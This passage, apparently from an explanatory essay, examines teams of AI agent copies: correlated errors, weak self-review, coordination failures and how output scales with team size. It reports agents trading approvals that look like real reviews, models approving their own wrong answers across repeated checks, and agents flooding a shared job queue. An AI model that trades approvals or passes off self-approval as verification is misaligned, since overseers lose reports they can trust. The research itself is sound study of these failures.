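| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The number of independent opinions cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between copies, so at a correlation of 0.6, going from 10 copies to 1,000 adds only about a tenth of an opinion. The statistician Leslie Kish used the idea in 1965 for surveys, where people from one neighbourhood tend to answer alike. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied it to five language models with a correlation of about 0.52 and found they were worth roughly 1.6 independent evaluations.

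In an invented example, eleven copies vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time. On 60% of questions they all give the same answer, and on the rest their errors are independent, so the correlation between their errors is 0.6. The majority is wrong 12.5% of the time, compared with about 1.2% for eleven independent agents with the same error rate, and adding more copies can't bring that below 12%. Even when all eleven agree, there is a 19% chance that they are wrong, hardly better than the 20% for one copy alone.

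### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority's output. This can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. In the 1980s, the Airbus A310 used a related arrangement in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed.

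In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. It had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

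Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 that the paper's statistics imply for independent failures. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers.

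Programs from different universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded only that engineers should use the method with care and stop assuming that versions fail independently when calculating its reliability.

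Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 programs failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 expected by chance.

Most of the faults came from two conditions in the specification that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them, especially if the points lie nearly on a line. Agents from different companies, writing in different languages, made this mistake.

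Voting still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. Most of the benefit came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Each program came from a different combination of tool, model and language, so the experiment doesn't show how much repeated attempts by one model would have agreed.

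### How often models err alike

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave the same mathematics, science and general knowledge questions to up to 30 copies of each of 13 small open models. Thirty copies were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent agents, depending on the model. Increasing the number of copies from 2 to 30 raised the accuracy of their vote by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points.

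Voting among many copies of a model doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. If it gives the wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 45%, three copies might still vote for the right answer, but a thousand almost never will. Averaging estimates has the same problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked ten models for rough numerical guesses and found that about 87% of the squared error came from a bias that all copies of a model shared on a given question. Averaging many copies' guesses cut the error by only about 6%.

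Most of these models had to give their answer before explaining it, which probably made the copies more alike. Two models that reasoned first had a lower average correlation, 0.66 against 0.81 for the others, and voting among 30 copies of each raised accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Strong reasoning models may therefore do better than the headline numbers. All 13 models were much smaller than the best models of 2026.

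Mixing different models lowers the correlation between their errors, but less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

| Group | Correlation | Counts as | Vote compared with the best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.64 to 0.93 | 1.07 to 1.53 | Not applicable |
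| Five small models from different developers (same study) | 0.54 | 1.58 | 2.5 points worse |
| The best mix of five models (same study) | 0.37 | 2.01 | 3.4 to 4.3 points worse |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 0.2 points better |

The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas a unanimous answer from independent judges would almost certainly have been right.

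In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4%.

Better models also tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. On another they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for guessing. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies. (These figures count matching answers, so they can't go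 into the formula as *r*.)

Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt weak candidates, but when one model misjudges an applicant, there is a good chance the next will too.

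### A copy that checks its own work

Correlated errors matter most when one copy checks another's work. If a lead copy has one helper write a report and another review it, the review helps only if the second copy catches what the first missed.

Models are bad at correcting text they take to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted identical errors in a model's own output and in text from outside, and found that models often corrected the errors in the outside text but not those in their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for this "blind spot" across 14 open models that don't reason at length. Models corrected more of their own errors when made to write a word such as "However" after the error, so they don't lack the ability. A fresh copy reads the work as someone else's, so it ought to do better.

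In Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. On a measure that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms, a fresh copy scored 28.6% and the copy that had written the work scored 27.1%, but the difference isn't reliable. Two fresh copies together found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh copy and one model from another developer found 56.7%.

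Two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, which weakens the case for mixing models. The gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song, the sole author, also couldn't verify some of the records for the same-model reviews.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six open models questions about medical images, then had each model judge its own answers in a fresh context. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own mistakes than another model's, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, although nobody told them whose answer it was.

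Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, because 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error. After five rounds of checking and revising, 67% to 96% of the answers that began wrong, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but had been approved. A person reading the record would see an answer that had passed five checks.

Models are not always worst at judging their own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on marking hard mathematics, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with errors in Gemini's answers. All three models found errors by the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 easiest to spot. Some apparent self-preference may arise because a good model's mistakes are harder to find.

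Checking works better when the checker can run something. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work by typing commands to a computer. They nearly always checked their work and caught 61% of their wrong solutions on average. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, but they repaired only about half of the errors they found.

### Eighteen agents and one name

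Copies can also go wrong together when each one acts sensibly. Anthropic reported several examples in August 2026. When thirty agents running the same model started building a game at the same moment, eighteen gave their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where the agents could write about anything, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". And when Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by tracing light rays). Those with similar projects hit similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

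The copies that all defected at the same time in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to each other, but they settled on one strategy that ruined their rewards. Hofstadter was right that players who think alike make the same choice, but these copies did not make the better choice he expected.

The worst example was a queue for computing jobs with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One employee doing this would be a nuisance, but every agent did it, and the queue received 2.4 million requests in one run and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and come from different developers.

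Copies become even more alike if they can see one another's choices. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study in which each agent had one of two meaningless options, saw what all the others had chosen, and chose again. Nobody asked the agents to agree, but most models drifted towards the majority, and groups of up to 1,000 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a consensus. Neither option was correct, so agreeing could not lead to a wrong answer. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups with real decisions to make also followed a majority or a leader over an expert who disagreed, even when the moderator had initially opposed the majority.

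So it is better for a lead copy to collect its helpers' answers before they read one another's. Discussion can still help afterwards, but most of the benefit comes from seeing one other copy's answer. On one set of school mathematics problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that accuracy rose by 26.5 points when a copy could revise its answer after seeing one other copy's, and by 26.6 points when it saw 29 others.

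### Identical agents and a leader

Computer scientists have known an extreme version of this problem since 1980, when Dana Angluin proved that identical processors in identical positions can't always choose a leader. For example, they can't do so in a ring where the processors have no names, run the same program without randomness, and can send messages only to their neighbours.

1. At the start, every machine is in the same state, so every machine sends the same messages.
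2. Every machine therefore receives the same messages, and since they all follow the same program, they all move to the same new state.
3. This repeats for as long as they run. If one machine ever declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same moment.

More intelligent copies wouldn't help, because they would all have the same idea at the same time. People do something similar, though less exactly, when they meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side.

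This is easy to fix. If each machine has a different number, the machines can agree that the lowest leads. A lead copy can number a thousand helpers by adding a few tokens to each one's instructions. Without labels, a random draw works. Two copies can each toss a coin and try again if the results match, so the chance that they are still tied after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. The draw should come from the software, though, because copies that think of the same branch name may well think of the same "random" number.

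The flooded queue has a similar fix, since each agent could wait a random time before asking again, and longer after every refusal. Language models choose their words partly by chance, which is presumably why 12 of the 30 agents picked some other branch name. But labels and random choices only help agents divide up the work, and a numbered copy still has the weights that led it to work out the wrong circle.

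### Where sameness helps

Whether correlated errors are bad depends on what the commander needs. Suppose he has to hold ten bridges, with a copy at each, and each copy has a 90% chance of holding its bridge.

| What the commander needs | Copies that fail independently | Copies that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All ten bridges | 35% | 90% |
| At least one bridge | Almost 100% | 90% |

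A commander whose plan needs every part to succeed is better off with subordinates who fail together. When one success is enough, as in searching for an answer or checking for mistakes, he is better off with subordinates who fail separately. Most reasons for asking another copy's opinion fall into the second case.

Sameness also makes mistakes easier to correct. Once somebody notices that the agents are computing the wrong circle, one line in their shared instructions can correct them all, while Knight and Leveson would have had to teach their students one by one. Napoleon spent years finding out what each of his marshals could and couldn't do, but a developer who learns how one copy responds to an order knows roughly how they all will, as long as their contexts are similar. A copy that has lost contact won't get the correction, though, and a mistaken correction spreads as quickly as a good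 one.

An enemy who gets hold of the model can exploit the same regularity, because he can test tricks on his own copy as often as he likes. Wellington could study Napoleon's past battles, but he couldn't test a plan on Napoleon before Waterloo. Suppose a trick has a 10% chance of working on any one defender. If the enemy uses it untested against a hundred independent defenders, it fools about ten. Against a hundred copies, it has a 10% chance of fooling all of them and otherwise fools none, so the average is also ten. But an enemy who has tested his tricks will use only one that works, and it will fool all hundred copies.

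### What independence costs

The easiest remedy is to give the copies different instructions or different information. If the mistake is in the context, leaving it out may be enough. Napoleon could have given a fresh copy of himself the cavalry reports without his conclusion about the Prussians, then asked where it thought the Prussians were.

Rewording the prompt does little to fix mistakes that come from the weights. Kohli's judges stayed about equally correlated under three versions of the prompt. Naming the kind of error to look for works better. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for missing steps in flawed reasoning. They found 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that listed types of error, and they wrongly flagged 20% of sound arguments in both cases. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, they found 90% but also flagged half of the sound arguments.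 The lead copy also has to suspect what kind of mistake it might be making, which Napoleon failed to do.

Delegating to different models gives the lead copy more independent judgments, but it loses much of the benefit of using copies. Models from separate developers are trained separately, so the lead copy has to learn each one's goals and whether to trust it, as Napoleon did with his marshals. Different models are also worse at interpreting one another's signals, as the mixed pairs were in the cat and dog game. And a vote may give worse answers than the strongest member would alone, which happened in Fortuna and Bertalanič's mixed groups on questions with one right answer. On questions that called for rough estimates, though, a mix of five small models beat its best member because their biases partly cancelled out.

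A sensible compromise is to have copies do the work and bring in a different model only as a reviewer. A reviewer doesn't have to coordinate with anyone and needs no power to act, so its aims matter less, though a careless or hostile one could still approve bad work. The reviewer has to be about as good as the copies it reviews. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't find the errors of the two stronger models. But according to Kim and colleagues' results, the models good enough to review one another are also the most likely to share mistakes.

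Tests that run outside any model are the best protection where they exist. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's school mathematics problems, a vote of 30 copies was right about 34% of the time, but at least one of the 30 had the right answer 54% of the time. A test that recognises a right answer would recover the whole difference without changing the model or its aims. These tests take time and money, and many jobs have none. For example, nobody can try out a battle plan before the battle. Copies that write their own tests may also build the mistake into them. An agent that believes the smallest circle enclosing three points always passes through all of them will write a test that expects it to.

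Jin and colleagues had the most success when the model first chose a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from the most likely alternative. A fresh copy, told neither answer, then looked for that detail, and its report determined the result. This method reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 points compared with the best other method that hid the first answer. On the morning of 18 June, the equivalent would have been to ask what the French would see if the Prussians were marching to join Wellington, agree to believe whatever a patrol found, and send one to the roads west of Wavre.

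## How much does a team of copies get done?

Napoleon sent 33,000 men to pursue the Prussians, so they could not fight at Waterloo. Whether that was a good decision depended on what those men would have done if he had kept them. Similarly, whether a lead copy should send out helpers depends on what it could have done with the tokens they use.

The obvious comparison for a team is one copy that does the whole job. A team usually finishes sooner, so comparing only the time taken favors the team. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that run long research projects, notes that several agents can use more computing than one in the same number of hours, so it counts every token the agents read or write. For a team with a lead copy, that total has to include the tokens the lead uses to write briefs, read reports and check the work.

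A second baseline for a team is the same number of copies working independently, with only the best result kept. If ten independent copies do as well as ten that share a forum, the forum didn't help. *Stateless Language Agents* cites a comparison of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens, in which agents at first improved faster than a set of independent attempts but then fell behind. On a fixed budget, several short sessions could therefore beat one long one.

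The task also has to be hard enough to show which method is better. On a well-known puzzle about packing 26 circles, two methods came within a thousandth of the best known score after 0.67 million tokens, and from then on the puzzle mostly measured which one got there first. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a guide to building such teams, notes that adding agents changes each agent's context, the budget and the complexity of the whole system, so a team may win because of the extra tokens rather than the teamwork.

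### When the parts are independent

Searching software for security flaws suits a team because missing a flaw in one file doesn't hinder the search of another. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Mythos Preview the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The copies shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on its own assigned section of code.

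The team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. The lone agents found 21 with 6.5 million. That makes the team look about three times as productive per token, but roughly half of its flaws were in parts of the projects that the lone agents had no instructions to search. Within the code that both searched, Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. (The rounded figures give about five flaws per million tokens for the team and three for the lone agents, a modest gap for one run of each.)

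So the team's advantage came mostly from its freedom to look wherever flaws were easiest to find. A lead copy that assigns sections in advance gives up that freedom to make sure a copy searches each one. The copies in the team also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The team and the lone agents had only 12 flaws in common. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, although the lone agents found just nine flaws that the team missed.

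A similar team of Opus 4.8 copies found 41 flaws. The choice of model probably mattered more here than whether the agents worked as a team or alone.

Dividing independent work can even improve it. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), AI agents planned the movements of robots on two floors, and robots on different floors could never collide. Each agent in a team saw only its own floor, while an agent working alone saw both. The team reached the targets for both floors in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 for the single agent, and the team's median time was about ten minutes shorter. The single agent never produced an unsafe plan, so it seems to have understood the rules, but it often stopped finding improvements before its plans were good enough.

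In Sun and colleagues' work, pairs of copies mostly did worse than one copy. But those pairs had to combine their facts, whereas an agent planning the first floor did no worse for not knowing about the second.

### When the parts depend on one another

Most large programs are harder to divide among agents because their parts have to fit together. This was true of Anthropic's fantasy game, for which Anthropic varied the size of the groups, from 10 to 80 agents, and the Claude model they ran on. Agents proposed changes to their group, and a change took effect once an agent merged it into the shared program. The share of proposals merged by the end is a rough measure of how well a group coordinated.

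The share of proposals that the agents merged fell as the groups grew, most steeply for the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In the runs with 80 agents, these two made 876 and 980 proposals but merged few, because proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. The newer models merged most of theirs.

Anthropic also measured how much agents worked on one another's files. For each file an agent worked on, it took the proportion that other agents had written, then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that never shares a file scores 0, and one that makes only small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1.

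Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low. Their agents had avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 shared files to a relatively large extent and still merged most of its work. But even a high merge rate didn't lead to a good game. The games ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling screens, and were hard to learn.

Agents got similar results whether Anthropic gave them a structure or let them organise themselves. In one version of the instructions, Anthropic appointed one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. In another, it told the agents which teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. This made little difference presumably because a copy in charge knows no more than the others about what makes a game fun.

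Counts of merged changes can also mislead when the agents themselves decide what to merge. In November 2026 Hugging Face ran a team of agents for nine days. By its own count, they sent about 175,000 messages and merged more than 8,500 changes, or roughly 20 messages per change. The agents also traded approvals, which look the same as real reviews in the record, so some of those changes may have been merged because an agent wanted a favour in return.

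Organising can also use up time meant for the work. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. Four of them spent eleven minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

### Stepping on toes

Economists use a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ (lambda), to measure how much workers get in one another's way. If one worker produces one unit of output, *n* workers produce *n*^λ units, so ten workers do ten times as much as one when λ = 1 and no more than one when λ = 0. Real values usually lie between the two. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that in conventional models of technological progress, doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress.

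Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That is in line with economists' estimates for teams of people. The table shows what those values imply. Its last column instead assumes a job in which a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly.

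| Copies | Work done at λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0.6 | At λ = 0.7 | If a tenth must happen in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 63 | 126 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 251 | 631 | 10 |

If a team's speed grows as the number of copies raised to the power 0.6, ten copies finish a job in a quarter of the time one copy would take and use two and a half times the tokens. A hundred copies finish in a sixteenth of the time and use a little over six times the tokens. To go ten times as fast, a lead copy would need about 46 copies.

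The last column uses Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *n* copies work 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as one, and no number of copies can work more than 1/*s* times as fast. Ord's formula has no such limit, so it overestimates the speed of large teams on jobs with long chains of dependent steps. Research often has such chains, because researchers have to see the result of one experiment before designing the next.

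The results of *RoboTeam* (2026) also fit the view that teams use more tokens to finish sooner. GPT-6.1 Sol controlled groups of robot arms, either as a single agent or as one of three kinds of team. All four arrangements completed between 27 and 29 tasks. On tasks that both finished, the teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent at the median. The gap was wider for the largest groups of arms, where the single agent took 22 hours on the median task and a hierarchical team took 5.5. Under a six-hour limit, the teams completed 22 or 23 tasks and the single agent completed 14, so a time limit can make a team look more capable when it is only faster.

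According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports the same thing on a larger scale. The largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did much better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. A commander who can wait therefore has little reason to send 100 copies.

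None of these values is permanent. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, has said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains its models partly alongside other agents. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to have to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies, but now thinks models can learn to organise themselves. If he is right, λ will rise even if lead copies get no better at giving orders.

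### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. It is one of the Millennium Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, the agents used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, an average of 13 million tokens each.

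Brown told him that running many agents is a way to give a model more thinking time when nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. He said it is less efficient than running one agent because no agent has the whole context. He admitted that "we don't have very good science" on teams of this size.

Ord's range for λ gives a rough idea of how much time OpenAI saved by using 10,000 agents, which took not quite four days. At λ = 0.6, 10,000 agents do the work of 251, so one agent would have needed about two and a half years, and 1,000 agents about 15 days. The 10,000 agents would also have used 40 times as many tokens as the single one. These numbers are only illustrative, since Ord estimated λ for a different model. The single agent's time would be one year at λ = 0.5 and six years at 0.7. A single agent would also have had to summarise its own work many times, and might have lost track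 of what it was doing.

Brown doesn't know whether the run needed 10,000 agents. He thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI didn't try it because such runs cost too much. He credited the model for the success and said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

The history of the announcement supports him a little. The day before, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced that he and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, had solved three closely related problems. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that both efforts used the same broad approach. It also reports that Buckmaster, who accused OpenAI of rushing to overtake him, wrote that a mathematician and a language model could now do such work in a month. The pair's results suggest that the approach and the quality of the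 models accounted for much of the progress, but they don't show that the swarm was unnecessary, because they were not the full solution.

### Problems that only a team solved

If copies add only speed, a single copy with enough time should eventually do whatever a team can. Park, Kontonis and colleagues found cases where a single copy didn't (*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, 2026). Their teams were identical copies that had no lead or fixed roles and shared a log of results and failures.

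So that the copies would not all do the same thing, each had to claim a numbered slot, which the software would give to only one copy, and then declare an approach different from those already claimed. A copy could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and it still had to keep a variation of its own.

Park and colleagues ran one of their tests on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules, goal and controls. Each game has six to ten levels. They used copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games and counted a game as solved only if a copy cleared every level.

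| | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one copy, working separately | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Solved by at least one copy, working together | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Separate copies needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

In one game, called LP85, 64 copies working alone all failed, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of trials. Having five chances instead of one doesn't easily explain the gap. Given those 64 failures, a lone copy probably has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, and at least one of five separate copies with a 5% chance each would succeed only about 23% of the time. A single copy with five times the usual number of moves cleared each level of the game in at most 10% of its trials.

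The other tests show how a team gets further. In one, copies wrote programs to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. One copy suggested placing each tile where it would touch the most tiles already in the rectangle, but its program was slow and the score did not improve for half an hour. A second copy rebuilt the idea from the first one's message, without reading its code, and made a thorough search fast enough to be useful. A third then counted contact with the rectangle's walls as well as with other tiles. The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 solo runs and 0.894 for the best published result. The 20 teams of three used the same total number of agent-hours as the solo runs.

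In the longest test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. They got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four copies working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes. The team was behind for the first hour.

Teams did worse when each copy had too few moves or tokens. When five copies shared one copy's allowance of moves, they did worse than one copy working alone, and on LP85 they never got past the first level. Across all the games, separate copies were ahead of the team until each copy had written about 400,000 tokens. After that, the team's gains outweighed the extra work of coordinating. Five communicating copies wrote nearly twice as many tokens as five separate ones, but matching their results with separate copies would have taken 4.9 times as many tokens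 as the team used.

The copies also need a way to tell whether they are making progress. In the games, clearing a level proved that an idea worked. Two communicating copies did no better than two separate ones on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks where the feedback may not reliably rank half-finished solutions. A team that can't recognise a good idea may spread a bad one just as easily, as the copies that followed a majority did in earlier experiments.

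Most of the gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from four of the 25 games, and teams did slightly worse than separate copies on seven. Park and colleagues also note that the benchmark is now easy for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. A single copy of a better model could therefore have done what took five cooperating copies of Sonnet 4.6, which fits Brown's view that the model matters most. But a lead copy has to work with the model it has, and for a job near the limit of that model's ability, a small team that shares its findings seems worth trying.

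The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he argues that adding agents mostly speeds up work and helps much less with solving harder problems. He ranks the possible returns from best to worst. The best cases are power laws, where output grows as input raised to some exponent. To double its output, a team needs 4 times as much input if the exponent is 0.5, 32 times as much if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times as much if it is 0.1. In the next category, each tenfold increase in input adds the same fixed amount of output, and in the one below that, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams fits these last two categories, though he wishes there were more of it.

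He also mentions that OpenAI's token use per researcher had grown 124-fold while experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold. If the relationship is a power law, the exponent is about 0.1. This isn't a clean measure of teamwork, since researchers use tokens for many other things and an experiment needs computers as well as ideas.

Naam and Ord can both be right, because Ord measures how much sooner a team finishes a job and Naam measures how much harder a job it can do. A hundred copies might finish routine work in a sixteenth of the time and still fail at a problem that ten could not solve. Park and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this, since their teams of five solved a game that a single copy with five times the budget could not. But they tested no teams larger than five on those games, and they acknowledge that returns may diminish beyond that size.

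### Dividing a job

A lead copy can learn a good deal by giving one piece of the job to a single copy and a similar piece to a small team, then comparing the tokens and hours each used per result that passed an outside check. If the team does better only on hours, the choice depends on whether the job is urgent.

An AI that delegates to copies of itself should divide the job so that the copies need to share as little information as possible. For example, it could assign each copy a different floor of robots, but it should keep two functions that pass each other values with the same copy. If there is no good way to divide the job, it is safer to have one copy write while the others research or review, as in Cognition's later teams. Each helper also needs enough tokens to make progress after reading its brief and getting started.

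A wrong choice usually shows in the record of the work before it shows in the result.

| Choice | Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to divide the job | It was small enough for one copy | Helpers spend most of their tokens reading the background |
| How many copies to use | Too many | Each extra copy brings more messages and no earlier finish |
| | Too few | Independent pieces wait while the lead copy fills its own context |
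| Where to cut | Through parts that depend on one another | Pieces pass their own tests and fail together, or copies abandon their changes |
| Who owns each piece | Nobody does | Two copies hand in the same function |
| | Ownership is too strict | Idle copies wait for a slow one, or see a fault in its file and leave it |
| How much each copy may spend | Too little | Every copy gets through the easy start and none gets further |
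| How much they talk | Too little | Several copies report the same dead end |
| | Too much | Most messages are about who does what |
| Who accepts the work | The copies approve one another's | Approvals arrive quickly and mention no test |
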